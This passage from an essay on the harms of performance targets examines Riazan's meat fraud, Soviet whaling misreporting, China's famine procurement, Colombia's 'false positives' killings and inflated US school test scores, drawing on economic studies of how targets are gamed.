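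Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a similar province whose leader was at least as much of a bully and just as determined to win. Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons in 1959, of which it had bought 37,000, but its fake receipts came to less than 1,000 tons. Gorlizki argues that Kirov's leader sacked people so often that nobody trusted anyone enough to commit a serious fraud together. Two provinces cannot settle the question, but the comparison suggests that the damage from a target depends on how well the people under it can cooperate, as well as on how hard their superior pushes.

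Khrushchev also had a poor basis for choosing Riazan. The province had apparently tripled its milk output between 1953 and 1958, so it looked like the obvious place to triple meat production. Officials later testified that local leaders had been falsifying the milk figures since about 1954. By choosing the province with the best figures, Moscow had selected leaders who were practised at falsifying them, and it then gave them a much harder target.

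Riazan seems to have ended up worse off than it would have been without the pledge, because a short-lived gain was followed by the ruin of its farms. Its real deliveries in 1959 were higher than the year before, but they included young cattle that farms needed for later years. The province's collective farms ended up with debts of about 350 million rubles and 2.6 million in the bank. Many could not pay their workers, some of whom stopped turning up. Nationally, published meat production fell slightly in 1960 and 1961. Nobody has estimated what Riazan would have produced under its original plan, and the comparison with Kirov does not help, because Kirov ran a reckless campaign too.

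Harrison argues that the lying probably limited the harm. If Larionov had met more of the target with real meat, he would have had to slaughter even more of the herd. False reports can spare real resources in this way as long as the state does not act on them. In China at the same time, officials did act on them and took grain from villages on the basis of invented harvests, with terrible results.

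Moscow received early warnings of the deception. In the spring of 1959, inspectors found it on 11 state farms, but Larionov's team travelled to Moscow and had the investigation stopped. That October, the statistical office sent two officials to investigate 26,300 tons of meat that had appeared in ten days, but recalled them when Larionov complained. In April 1960, an employee of a purchasing office wrote to Khrushchev asking where the meat was. The employee's district Party leader gathered more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries who called the employee a slanderer.

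The scheme collapsed in the autumn of 1960, and Larionov killed himself that September as the Party prepared to dismiss him. The false meat reports had lasted less than two years, but they continued for roughly a year and a half after the first inspectors found deception. Counting from the milk figures, the lag was about six years. Five officials in Riazan lost their Party membership and none went on trial, though many regional leaders in other provinces lost their posts after the investigations that followed. In May 1961 the government made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison. Khrushchev's colleagues brought up the affair when they removed him in 1964.

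### Whaling

Soviet whalers did the opposite of Larionov. They met their targets with real whales, told Moscow the truth and lied to everyone else.

The Soviet Union signed the 1946 convention that set up the International Whaling Commission, which limited catches and banned the killing of certain species, calves and nursing mothers. The Soviet plan set targets for gross output by weight without regard to those limits. Rotten carcasses counted as well as fresh ones, and crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest away. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, whalers who met the target earned a bonus of 25 to 60% of their salary, and planners often raised the next year's target to the level just achieved. Raising targets in this way encouraged people in factories to hold back, but it seems to have had less of that effect at sea, where fleets competed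 publicly for awards and workers who fell behind were easy to replace.

Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales, about 179,000 more than they reported. This difference understates the deception because the fleets over-reported some species that they were allowed to catch. Officials at a meeting in Moscow in 1961 heard that 60% of the Soviet Antarctic fleets' kills broke the rules.

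Inspectors' reports show that the target took priority each time it conflicted with a rule. In 1966, 73% of the whales caught by the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in the North Pacific were illegal, and the fleet still missed its plan. In 1968 the fleet received two telegrams at once. In one, a senior official in the fisheries ministry objected to the killing of undersized whales. In the other, two officials proposed adding 12,000 tons to the target. The inspectors issued strict warnings, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors to make sure the fleet fulfilled the plan.

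Several whale populations crashed. Soviet ships killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere and reported 2,710. They took about 25,000 of these in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand soon had to close because too few whales were left. Humpbacks around the Pacific islands were still scarce fifty years later. In the North Pacific, the fleets killed 681 right whales, a fully protected species, and reported 11. A 2011 estimate put the eastern population at about 30 animals.

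False data also led the regulators to make things worse. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 to encourage them to hunt females, which were already badly depleted.

The Soviet target was only partly responsible for the whales' decline. Norway, Japan and the Netherlands resisted lower catch limits for years, Japanese whalers also falsified data, and other fleets would probably have killed some of the whales that Soviet ships took. This argument is weakest for right whales, which other nations had largely agreed to leave alone, and for the southern humpbacks, which collapsed suddenly. The target almost certainly left both far worse off.

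It is less clear whether the target also failed the people who set it. Planners wanted output and got it for about two decades. They also said they wanted to preserve stocks for the future, and their own scientists warned them repeatedly, in secret reports, that the whales were running out. An official who reads such reports and raises the target anyway is in a very different position from the town that had never heard of drilling. The result was displacement for the industry, because each year's tonnage reduced later catches, and reversal for the whales and for the countries that relied on the Commission.

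The Soviet Union's large illegal whale catches began in 1948 and stopped in 1972, when international observers began sailing on whaling ships. Norway had proposed the observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union and others delayed the scheme. Some cheating continued after 1972, because Soviet and Japanese observers watched each other's fleets and at least some of the Japanese observers went along with it. Foreign scientists and whalers had suspected the Soviet Union since the 1950s but did not know the scale of the catches, and they avoided a formal accusation partly for fear that the country would leave the International Whaling Commission. The public learned the truth in November 1993, 21 years after the large catches stopped, when Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine biologists in Texas.

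### Growth and the reforms after 1965

Most Soviet output was real, despite scandals like these. *Economic Strategies in the “Khrushchev Decade” (2024)* reports that in the 1950s the Soviet economy, like those of Germany and Japan, grew faster than those of the United States and Britain. People ate better and lived considerably longer.

Official statistics greatly exaggerated Soviet economic growth. They showed national income rising about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8% a year. In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Seliunin published a recalculation in a Moscow magazine that put the rise at six- or sevenfold, or a little over 3% a year. The CIA, which based its estimates largely on Soviet figures for physical output, put growth between the two but much nearer the lower figure.

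Most of the gap between official Soviet growth figures and Khanin's lower estimates came from hidden price rises, and little of it from goods that were reported but never made. A factory with a target in rubles could change a product slightly, call it new and get a higher price for it, and statisticians counted much of the increase as extra output. This inflated the proxy enormously, but even by Khanin's estimates the economy grew severalfold.

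Growth does not show that the targets helped, because the Soviet economy might have grown faster without them. *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms (2025)* comes closest to comparing the two cases. It estimates a long-term trend for the Soviet Union using the synthetic control method, which combines data from other countries into a stand-in for the Soviet economy. From 1963 Soviet income per head fell below that trend, by about 12% on the preferred estimate. The paper relates this to the government's decision in late 1962 to abandon its plans for giving regional managers more independence. This is some evidence that central control lowered incomes, but it cannot separate the effect of output targets from the rest of central control or from the many other changes in those years.

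Soviet leaders knew that their indicators were bad and kept changing them. In 1965 Alexei Kosygin's government gave less weight to gross output and tied bonuses mainly to sales and profit, so that factories would stop making things nobody wanted. But factories could usually sell such goods anyway, because shortages were chronic and buyers had no other supplier. Profit was not much better as a guide, since planners set the prices, and a product could be profitable simply because its official price was too high. Ministries still had to answer for total volume and passed that pressure down to factories. A 1979 reform promoted a measure of net output, so that factories would no longer get credit for using expensive materials, but this too depended on prices and norms that officials set and managers could influence.

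The reformers kept changing how they measured a factory's performance but left a large bonus attached to the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of the teacher's two tasks suggests weakening the bonus when nobody can find a good measure, but that was hard in a system with few other ways to direct a factory. The ratchet also survived, because the previous year's results were still the best information planners had for setting new targets.

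False reporting (pripiski) also continued. Party investigators had been writing about it since the 1930s, so it took only a few years to expose. In 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that "pripiski are a system" and that prosecutions were rare at enterprises of every level. The official said the authorities concentrated on enterprises, which were minor offenders, and eased off as the offenders became more important. The practice lasted until the planned economy ended, more than half a century after the state had identified it.

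## Targets that cost lives: grain in China and body counts in Colombia

Chinese officials in 1958 faced much the same pressure as the officials in Riazan, and many of them also reported food that did not exist. In China, the state then collected its share. The famine of 1959 to 1961 was the deadliest in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths, most of them in the countryside. More than forty years later, the Colombian army began rewarding soldiers for killing guerrillas, and some soldiers killed civilians and passed them off as guerrillas. The harm in both cases is beyond doubt, but how much of it came from the target is much less clear.

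### From yield targets to empty stores

China began collectivising its farms cautiously in 1952. *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017) reports that peasants could join and leave the early cooperatives, which had 20 to 200 households each, and that farm output grew by 4.6% a year until 1957. In 1958 the Communist Party launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to build heavy industry quickly with resources from the countryside. The Party merged the cooperatives into 24,000 compulsory communes with an average of 5,000 households each. Peasants now ate free meals in communal kitchens and earned nothing extra by working harder.

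That year the central government also began setting grain yield targets for most counties. The targets varied by location, but all seem to have been unrealistically high. Officials whose counties fell short could still report that they had met the target, and the official figures came to overstate the harvest. The state took part of each harvest to feed the cities, fill its reserves and pay for imports of industrial equipment. It took 46 million tons in 1957, 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959, although the 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the 1958 harvest.

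Villagers had few ways to make up the difference. The government had banned private stores of grain and sometimes ran fierce campaigns against hiding it. It had also closed the food markets and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. Officials collected the grain around November 1959, the communal stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Old people and young children were the most likely to die.

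The central government later blamed local officials, claiming that their inflated reports had led it to overestimate the harvest. This explanation suited the people who had set the targets. Researchers have since found several other reasons why the state took too much grain.

### How much of the famine the target explains

The most direct evidence comes from *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017), which compared counties on either side of the boundaries between target zones. These neighbours should have had similar land and weather, so a sudden difference in deaths at the boundary probably came from the difference in targets. Liu and Zhou found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and then to famine. A target one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a county's target and the average) raised the death rate in 1960 by 18 per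 thousand, or 1,800 more deaths in a county of 100,000 people.

This is a very large effect, and the method is about as good as is possible in a historical study. But it compares high targets with even higher ones, so we cannot use it to estimate how many people would have died in a county with no target.

Ambition also affected how much grain officials took. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternates had a lot to gain from promotion, because full members had far more status and power. A full member's next step was the Politburo, which very few could hope to enter. Under alternates, excess procurement was about 3% higher and there were about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculate that a leader's rank explains about 17% of the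 excess death rate. The Party did not assign leaders to provinces at random, so some of this difference may have other causes.

Meng and her co-authors report that, even after procurement, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. The famine therefore depended on how unevenly that food was distributed. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

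Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from the more productive regions. Suppose a fertile county normally grows 400 kilograms of grain per person, a poor county grows 250, and the state wants to leave 220 in each. It plans to take 180 from the fertile county and 30 from the poor one. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 320 and 200, and the state still takes the planned amounts, the fertile county keeps only 140 and the poor one 170. If the state had adjusted its quotas to the real harvest, it would have taken 100 from the fertile county and nothing from the poor one, leaving 220 and 200.

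Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the deaths. It works even if nobody lies, because planners used past harvests as a proxy for the current one. That was reasonable while output grew almost every year, but disastrous when it fell. This is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure than to cheating. To make sure that false reports were not driving their results, Meng and colleagues estimated the real harvests from weather, soil and other data that officials had not manipulated.

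Kasahara and Li used county records to estimate how many excess deaths in 1960 would have been avoided if one factor at a time had stayed as it was in 1957.

| Factor held at its 1957 level | Fall in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest that the state took | 60% |
| Farm output | 46% |
| Rules linking procurement to past and current harvests | 29% |
| Grain exports | 12% |
| Weather | 10% |

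These percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlapped and made one another worse. Death rates rose steeply once average consumption in a county fell below about 1,800 calories. A county might have stayed above that level after a poor harvest or heavy procurement, but not after both.

The grain exports are perhaps the hardest part to excuse. Between 1957 and 1959 the government raised them from 1.9 to 4.1 million tons to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment. Kasahara and Li calculate that the 9.6 million tons exported during the Great Leap could have fed between 17 and 39 million people for three years. The 12% in the table is a more modest estimate, partly because it assumes that exports stayed at their 1957 level instead of stopping.

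The fall in output matters more and had little obvious connection to false reporting. The communes had weakened people's incentive to work, and the government had moved resources from farming into industry. Both would probably have reduced the harvest even without county yield targets.

Fear of punishment made all of this harder to correct. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts, just before the autumn procurement that emptied the stores. An official who feared being called a doubter had good reason to report a big harvest and then hand over the grain. The effect of this fear is hard to express as a percentage, because it contributed to most of the other causes.

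The targets and the procurement that went with them seem to explain a substantial part of the famine, but far from all of it. Even the 17% that Kung and Chen attribute to officials' careers would be about 2.8 million deaths, using the lowest estimate of the death toll. The planners' own aims suffered too, since the harvests of 1960 and 1961 were only about 70% of the 1958 level.

The failure lasted about three years, from the first yield targets to the end of the famine, and was corrected much sooner than the one in Soviet whaling. But deaths peaked within months of the 1959 grain procurement, so even a government that reacted within a year would have been too late to save many people. China's government was slow to stop exporting grain and start importing it.

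### Paying for bodies in Colombia

Armies had used body counts as a target before. During the Vietnam War, American commanders treated the number of enemy dead as their main measure of success, and some set quotas that officers had to meet to be promoted. Soldiers could earn extra beer or a few days at the beach for a confirmed kill. Veterans described a rule of thumb that any dead Vietnamese person counted as an enemy fighter. These accounts show that the count was badly inflated, but we can't tell from them how many civilians died because of the target.

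The evidence from Colombia is much better. Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 and greatly expanded the war against left-wing guerrillas. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the army offered strong rewards for killing guerrillas from 2003 to 2008. At first these were mostly informal, such as leave, medals and better chances of promotion. A secret directive of November 2005 added a schedule of cash payments, which were meant mainly for civilian informants, but soldiers received some of the money. The directive capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Units did not need approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards.

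Some units found it easier to kill civilians. They tended to choose people on the margins of society, such as petty criminals, homeless people and the mentally ill, and often lured them away with false promises. They then placed weapons on the bodies and reported the dead as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these murders "false positives". The staging was sometimes careless. One victim had boots on the wrong feet, and others had a finger on the trigger of an unfired gun. One soldier said that a killing earned 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays.

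Acemoglu and colleagues used records from a Jesuit research centre, which collected reports from the press, the clergy and other local sources. The table gives average deaths per municipality per year.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians whom the army killed and presented as fighters | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real fighters whom the army killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

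Murders of civilians rose about ninefold while killings of real fighters fell. Some of the murders would have happened anyway, because the practice was older than the rewards and the army nearly tripled during the decade. But even if we triple the earlier rate to allow for the larger army, these two factors leave about two-thirds of the murders between 2003 and 2008 unexplained. The rate then fell to almost nothing while the army was still large. This calculation is rough, and we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the end of the rewards and how much to the public attention that arrived at the same time.

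During the reward period, murders of civilians rose more in municipalities where colonels, rather than generals, commanded more of the brigades. The army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of many brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian military career, so colonels had more to gain from a high count. Murders also rose more where the courts were weaker, which Acemoglu and colleagues measured by the share of complaints about public officials that concerned the judiciary.

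In one brigade, an officer who confessed to 57 of these murders said that the colonel in command set targets for killings, wanted to top the national ranking and pushed out people who fell short. When a general took over and began to investigate, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

Across the country, though, the estimated effects of rank and courts are fairly small. Replacing every colonel with a general would have prevented about 6 or 7% of the murders, and bringing all courts up to the best standard about 10%. Neither would have much changed how many real fighters the army killed. The rewards applied everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison, so the case against them rests largely on how the murders rose and fell over time.

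The rewards do not seem to have made Colombia safer. Guerrilla attacks fell by about two-thirds nationally between the early 2000s and the reward period, but they fell no faster in areas commanded by colonels, who had the most reason to respond to the rewards. The army also carried out fewer attacks on armed groups in those areas. The larger army may have contributed to the national decline.

### Officers who gain from weak courts

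Acemoglu and colleagues explain these patterns by extending the multitask model. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into murdering civilians, and both can raise the official count. The murders raise it less when the courts catch more of them. Let α be the share of these murders that pass as combat kills, which is 0 if the courts catch them all and 1 if they catch none.

In a simplified version, an officer receives a reward s for each kill that passes, a share α of false kills pass, and putting effort a into false kills reduces the officer's gain by a²/2. The officer chooses a = sα and gains (sα)²/2 from the fraud. If the reward is 1 and the courts catch half of all false kills, the officer chooses 0.5 units of false kills and gains 0.125. With no working courts, the gain would be 0.5, so disabling them is worth up to 0.375 to the officer. Doubling the reward while the courts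 still work doubles the false kills to 1 unit, but it quadruples the value of disabling the courts to 1.5.

In this version, stronger rewards increase the motive to disable the check faster than they increase the fraud. An estimate based on how well the courts worked before the reward was introduced would be too optimistic, because the reward gives officers a reason to make the courts worse. Ambition has the same effect as a larger reward, so under this model colonels should do more damage than generals.

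The full model also includes officers who dislike risk and accidental killings of civilians. A cautious enough officer may prefer strong courts, because weak ones make the body count, and therefore the reward, less predictable. The model also helps test a more innocent explanation, that the army killed more bystanders because it fought harder. If so, places with weak courts should have had extra deaths among real fighters as well as civilians. Acemoglu and colleagues found no such increase in fighters' deaths.

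There is some evidence that officers weakened the courts. The judiciary's share of complaints rose by about two percentage points more where colonels ran all the brigades than where they ran none; the average share was 7%. This result is less secure than the others because, in some versions of the analysis, the courts in these places were already following a different trend in 2002. That difference disappears when the researchers remove extreme values, but they remain cautious about the result. They also cite case studies of officers who corrupted or obstructed the courts, and Guatemala's truth commission reached a similar conclusion about the country's civil war.

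### The toll and the trials

The killings fell sharply after 2008, when the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. A magazine had used the term "false positives" in September 2007, so at least part of the story had been public for about a year. Counting from 2003, the failure lasted about six years, most of them before the exposure.

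Punishment has taken much longer, and the main investigation is now run by the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement. In November 2026 the court raised its count of victims between 1990 and 2016 from 7,837 to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). The Jesuit centre's data, which Acemoglu and colleagues considered conservative, listed 1,513 victims for 1988 to 2011.

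Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports that the court has established in detail the circumstances of 2,702 deaths between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. The court's earlier, broader estimate for the same years was at least 6,402.

In the same month the court named ten retired generals as most responsible for the spread of the killings between 2005 and 2008. It found that a de facto policy had made combat kills the main indicator of success. One of the generals, Mario Montoya, led the army from 2006 to 2008. Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports that, according to the court, Montoya made this policy part of how the army worked, set up ways to hide the murders, and took measures that only appeared to deal with the irregularities. He and two others have refused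 to accept responsibility and face adversarial proceedings, which could send them to prison for up to 20 years if they lose. The court has asked the other seven to acknowledge their part.

Those who confess and help the victims' families can avoid prison. Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports that the court gave five commanders a sentence of this kind on 13 November 2026, over 35 victims in and around Dabeiba, in the north-west. They received five to six years of work such as rebuilding roads, clearing mines and searching for missing people. The court's first sentence against soldiers, from September 2025, became final only in mid-2026 (El Espectador, *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias*, 2026), nearly 18 years after the Soacha murders came to light.

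### Force, silence and missing checks

Both targets had the opposite of their intended effect, at least for the people whom the state was supposed to feed or protect. Coercive power is a large part of the reason. A Soviet manager could report meat that did not exist without touching any cattle, but a Colombian officer who wanted to report a false kill usually needed a body. Chinese officials could invent harvest figures, but they also had the power to take grain from people who needed it to survive and could not refuse, hide food or leave.

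The victims also had little influence over the people who set the targets. In the economists' models, a principal drops a bonus after learning that it does net harm, because the principal bears the loss. But Chinese planners could feed the cities and pay their foreign debts while the villages starved, and Colombian commanders could announce successes while poor families lost their sons.

People who might have reported the harm had good reasons to keep quiet. Chinese officials had seen what happened to Peng. In Colombia, weak local courts often could not protect witnesses from threats or murder. A United Nations investigator reported estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

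The Jesuit centre was independently recording murders in Colombia throughout the period. The army's own figures should also have raised suspicion, because it claimed to have killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, when estimates put their total strength at about 15,000. But Colombia had no audit measure that someone with authority over the army had to act on.

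China had even less independent checking. Kasahara and Li found that during the famine, grain procurement responded more to the current harvest in counties near a railway than in remote ones. They suggest that officials could more easily check whether the nearer counties were short of food, and could send some back. Elsewhere the state took its quota from harvests that no one had independently measured. Meng and colleagues had to use the 1990 census to estimate how badly each county had suffered, by counting the survivors born around the famine years.

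## School test scores checked against tests without stakes

American schools have had a much better independent check than China's communes or Colombia's army. Since 1969 the federal government has tested samples of pupils in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no rewards or penalties for schools or pupils. Over the past few decades, states have rewarded and punished schools for their results on separate state tests. Researchers can therefore see how much of the improvement on the state tests also appears on NAEP.

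### How the comparison works

Nearly every pupil takes a state test every year, and each version is usually much like the last. For each subject and grade, about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools per state take NAEP, usually every second year. Each pupil answers only some of a large pool of questions, and most schools never see a score of their own, so teachers gain little by preparing for it. This makes NAEP useful for auditing state test scores, but Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, describe it as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", since the public can hold politicians to account for a state's results.

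The tests use different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the original range to above about 54% of the others. If scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations on a state's own test but by 0.1 on NAEP, three-quarters of the state test gain did not appear on NAEP.

Schools can raise a state test score in several ways, and most of them should affect NAEP differently.

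| What a school does | State mathematics score | NAEP mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches mathematics better | Rises | Rises |
| Moves lessons from music to mathematics | Rises | Rises |
| Teaches only the topics on the state test | Rises | Rises less, or falls |
| Coaches pupils in the format of the state's questions | Rises | Barely changes |
| Keeps weak pupils away from the state test | Rises | Does not change |
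| Alters the answer sheets | Rises | Does not change |

The comparison is good at finding inflation but misses much of the displacement, because a mathematics test doesn't measure the loss of music lessons. A gap between the two tests can also arise without misconduct, since teachers who faithfully follow a state curriculum will help their pupils most on the topics in it, and NAEP may give those topics less weight.

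### Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, a national test without such stakes. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The gains on the state test were roughly two to four times as large. Pupils across the country also improved on NAEP in those years, so little of the Texas gain on NAEP was specific to the state.

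Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texan pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national improvement, but they gained even more on the state test.

The state test was most misleading about inequality. By 1998 it showed a gap between white and Black pupils that was about half as large as the gap on NAEP and shrinking quickly. On NAEP the gap was about one standard deviation in fourth-grade reading and had grown slightly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. If so, scores were inflated most for the children the policy was most meant to help. Part of the difference between the tests may also have arisen because some pupils had reached the top of the state test's scale and could not score higher.

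Schools could easily prepare for the Texas test because the state published the questions after each round and the next version looked much the same. Some schools hired outside contractors to help. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) examined individual questions to find out why results on the two tests diverged. Differences in the skills and question formats on the two tests explained the gap for fourth graders but not for eighth graders. The fourth-grade result fits narrowed teaching, in which children do learn, but only the material that is tested. Jacob also found considerable score inflation in several other states, including some with very different kinds of test.

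Kentucky offered teachers bonuses if their schools improved and threatened sanctions, such as outside intervention, if they did not. *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the state's large gains was real learning. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times those on NAEP, a national test without stakes. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores did not rise at all. A real gain of that size would have moved an average pupil above more than three-quarters of the original group.

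Teachers seem to have known why scores were rising. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that the scores rose because schools excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP. A researcher checked this by looking at how similar pupils had done on the state's own test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). The case shows that changes in who sits the test can also affect an audit test such as NAEP, and that a state test can help to check the audit even when the state test's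 own scores are inflated.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago and Atlanta

Cheating is the crudest way to raise a test score, but before the early 2000s nobody had systematically estimated how common it was. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched more than 700,000 sets of pupils' answers from Chicago between 1993 and 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had changed answers, told pupils what to write or taught them the questions in advance.

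They combined two kinds of evidence. The first was a jump in scores that disappeared the following year, as it should if pupils had not learned anything. They ranked each class's gain among all classes from 0 to 1, this year and next year, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class at 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next scores 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. A class at 0.98 whose pupils then make average progress, as we might expect after a very good teacher, scores 1.21.

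The second kind of evidence came from the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of correct answers for half the class. Jacob and Levitt searched for such runs, and for answers that were unusually similar across a class, whether on the whole test or on a few questions. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

An honest class can show either sign by chance, but the two signs are almost unrelated in ordinary classes, so few honest classes should show both strongly. Jacob and Levitt used classes with only moderately unusual answers to estimate how many would do so by chance, and treated the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoff, they estimated that 3.4 to 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year, which they summarise as at least 4 to 5%.

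The true rate of cheating was probably higher, because the method missed many cases. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets, it caught fewer than 60% of classes in which they had corrected six answers for half the pupils, and only 4% of those in which they had corrected three answers for a quarter of the pupils. It rarely flagged honest teachers, doing so only 2% of the time when they simulated a good teacher who raised scores as much as the six-answer corrections did.

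In spring 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting 117 classrooms under close supervision (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). A typical pupil gained about 15 points a year on this test.

| Type of class | Reading gain on the official test | Change on the retest a few weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
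| Large gain without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The second row may be the most worrying. The retest showed that these pupils had gained only 7.8 points, about half a year's progress, and cheating had hidden this from anyone who might have helped them.

Cheating on this scale still raises a city's average only slightly. If 5% of classes inflated their reading scores by 16 points, the average would rise by 0.8 points, or about 5% of a normal year's progress. That is far too little to explain gaps like those in Texas and Kentucky, so most of the inflation there must have come from something less serious than cheating.

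Cheating also increased with pressure. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon made pupils in some grades pass the test before moving up. About 1.1% of classes met the strictest definition of cheating on any one test. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65. Stronger classes, which were at little risk from the policies, showed no significant change. Jacob and Levitt call these changes in incentives relatively minor, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years.

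The district had been retesting about 100 classrooms a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that led to disciplinary action. After the 2002 retests, the student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

Atlanta had a much larger scandal. Georgia officials noticed that far too many wrong answers on the 2009 state test had been erased and changed to right ones. Investigators appointed by the governor reported in 2011 that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, 82 of whom had confessed, and found signs of cheating as far back as 2001. They blamed the district's demanding targets and a culture of fear that discouraged people from reporting the cheating. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

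### The gap across the country since 2009

Texas and Kentucky may have attracted attention because their gains looked too good. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) give a better estimate of ordinary score inflation. They compared grade 4 and 8 reading and mathematics results on state tests and NAEP in all 50 states and Washington DC between 2009 and 2024. They left out any two-year period in which a state changed its test or pass marks. Excluding the period that spanned the pandemic, they had 628 pairs of changes in state and NAEP results.

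On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. That difference would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Earlier researchers had found a larger difference, 0.08, in four states in the 1990s and in 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

If we add up the average changes for the five periods from 2009 to 2019, state scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations while NAEP scores fell by about 0.02. No single test measured the whole state gain, because states kept replacing their tests, but someone who relied on state results would have seen a decade of steady progress that did not appear in NAEP scores.

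reardon and colleagues do not claim that the whole gap is inflation. It could also arise because teachers follow state standards, which state tests match more closely than NAEP does. The 0.05 is therefore better evidence of how large the average inflation could be than of how large it was.

States with larger gains on their own test still tended to have larger gains on NAEP. Reardon and colleagues estimate the correlation between true changes on the two tests at 0.74 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. This estimate depends on a correction for linking error, which arises when a state places a new year's test on the previous year's scale. Without the correction, the correlation in recent years is only 0.58.

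States do not publish their linking errors, so reardon and colleagues inferred them from how much score changes differed between grades within a state. These differences had a variance of 0.0042 on state tests, but the true differences on NAEP had a variance of only 0.0004 to 0.0011. They attributed the remainder, about 0.003 to 0.004, to linking error. This assumes that the true differences between grades are no larger on the state test than on NAEP, which might be wrong if some grades face more pressure than others. An earlier study of a single state's test, using a different method, also implied a linking error of about 0.004.

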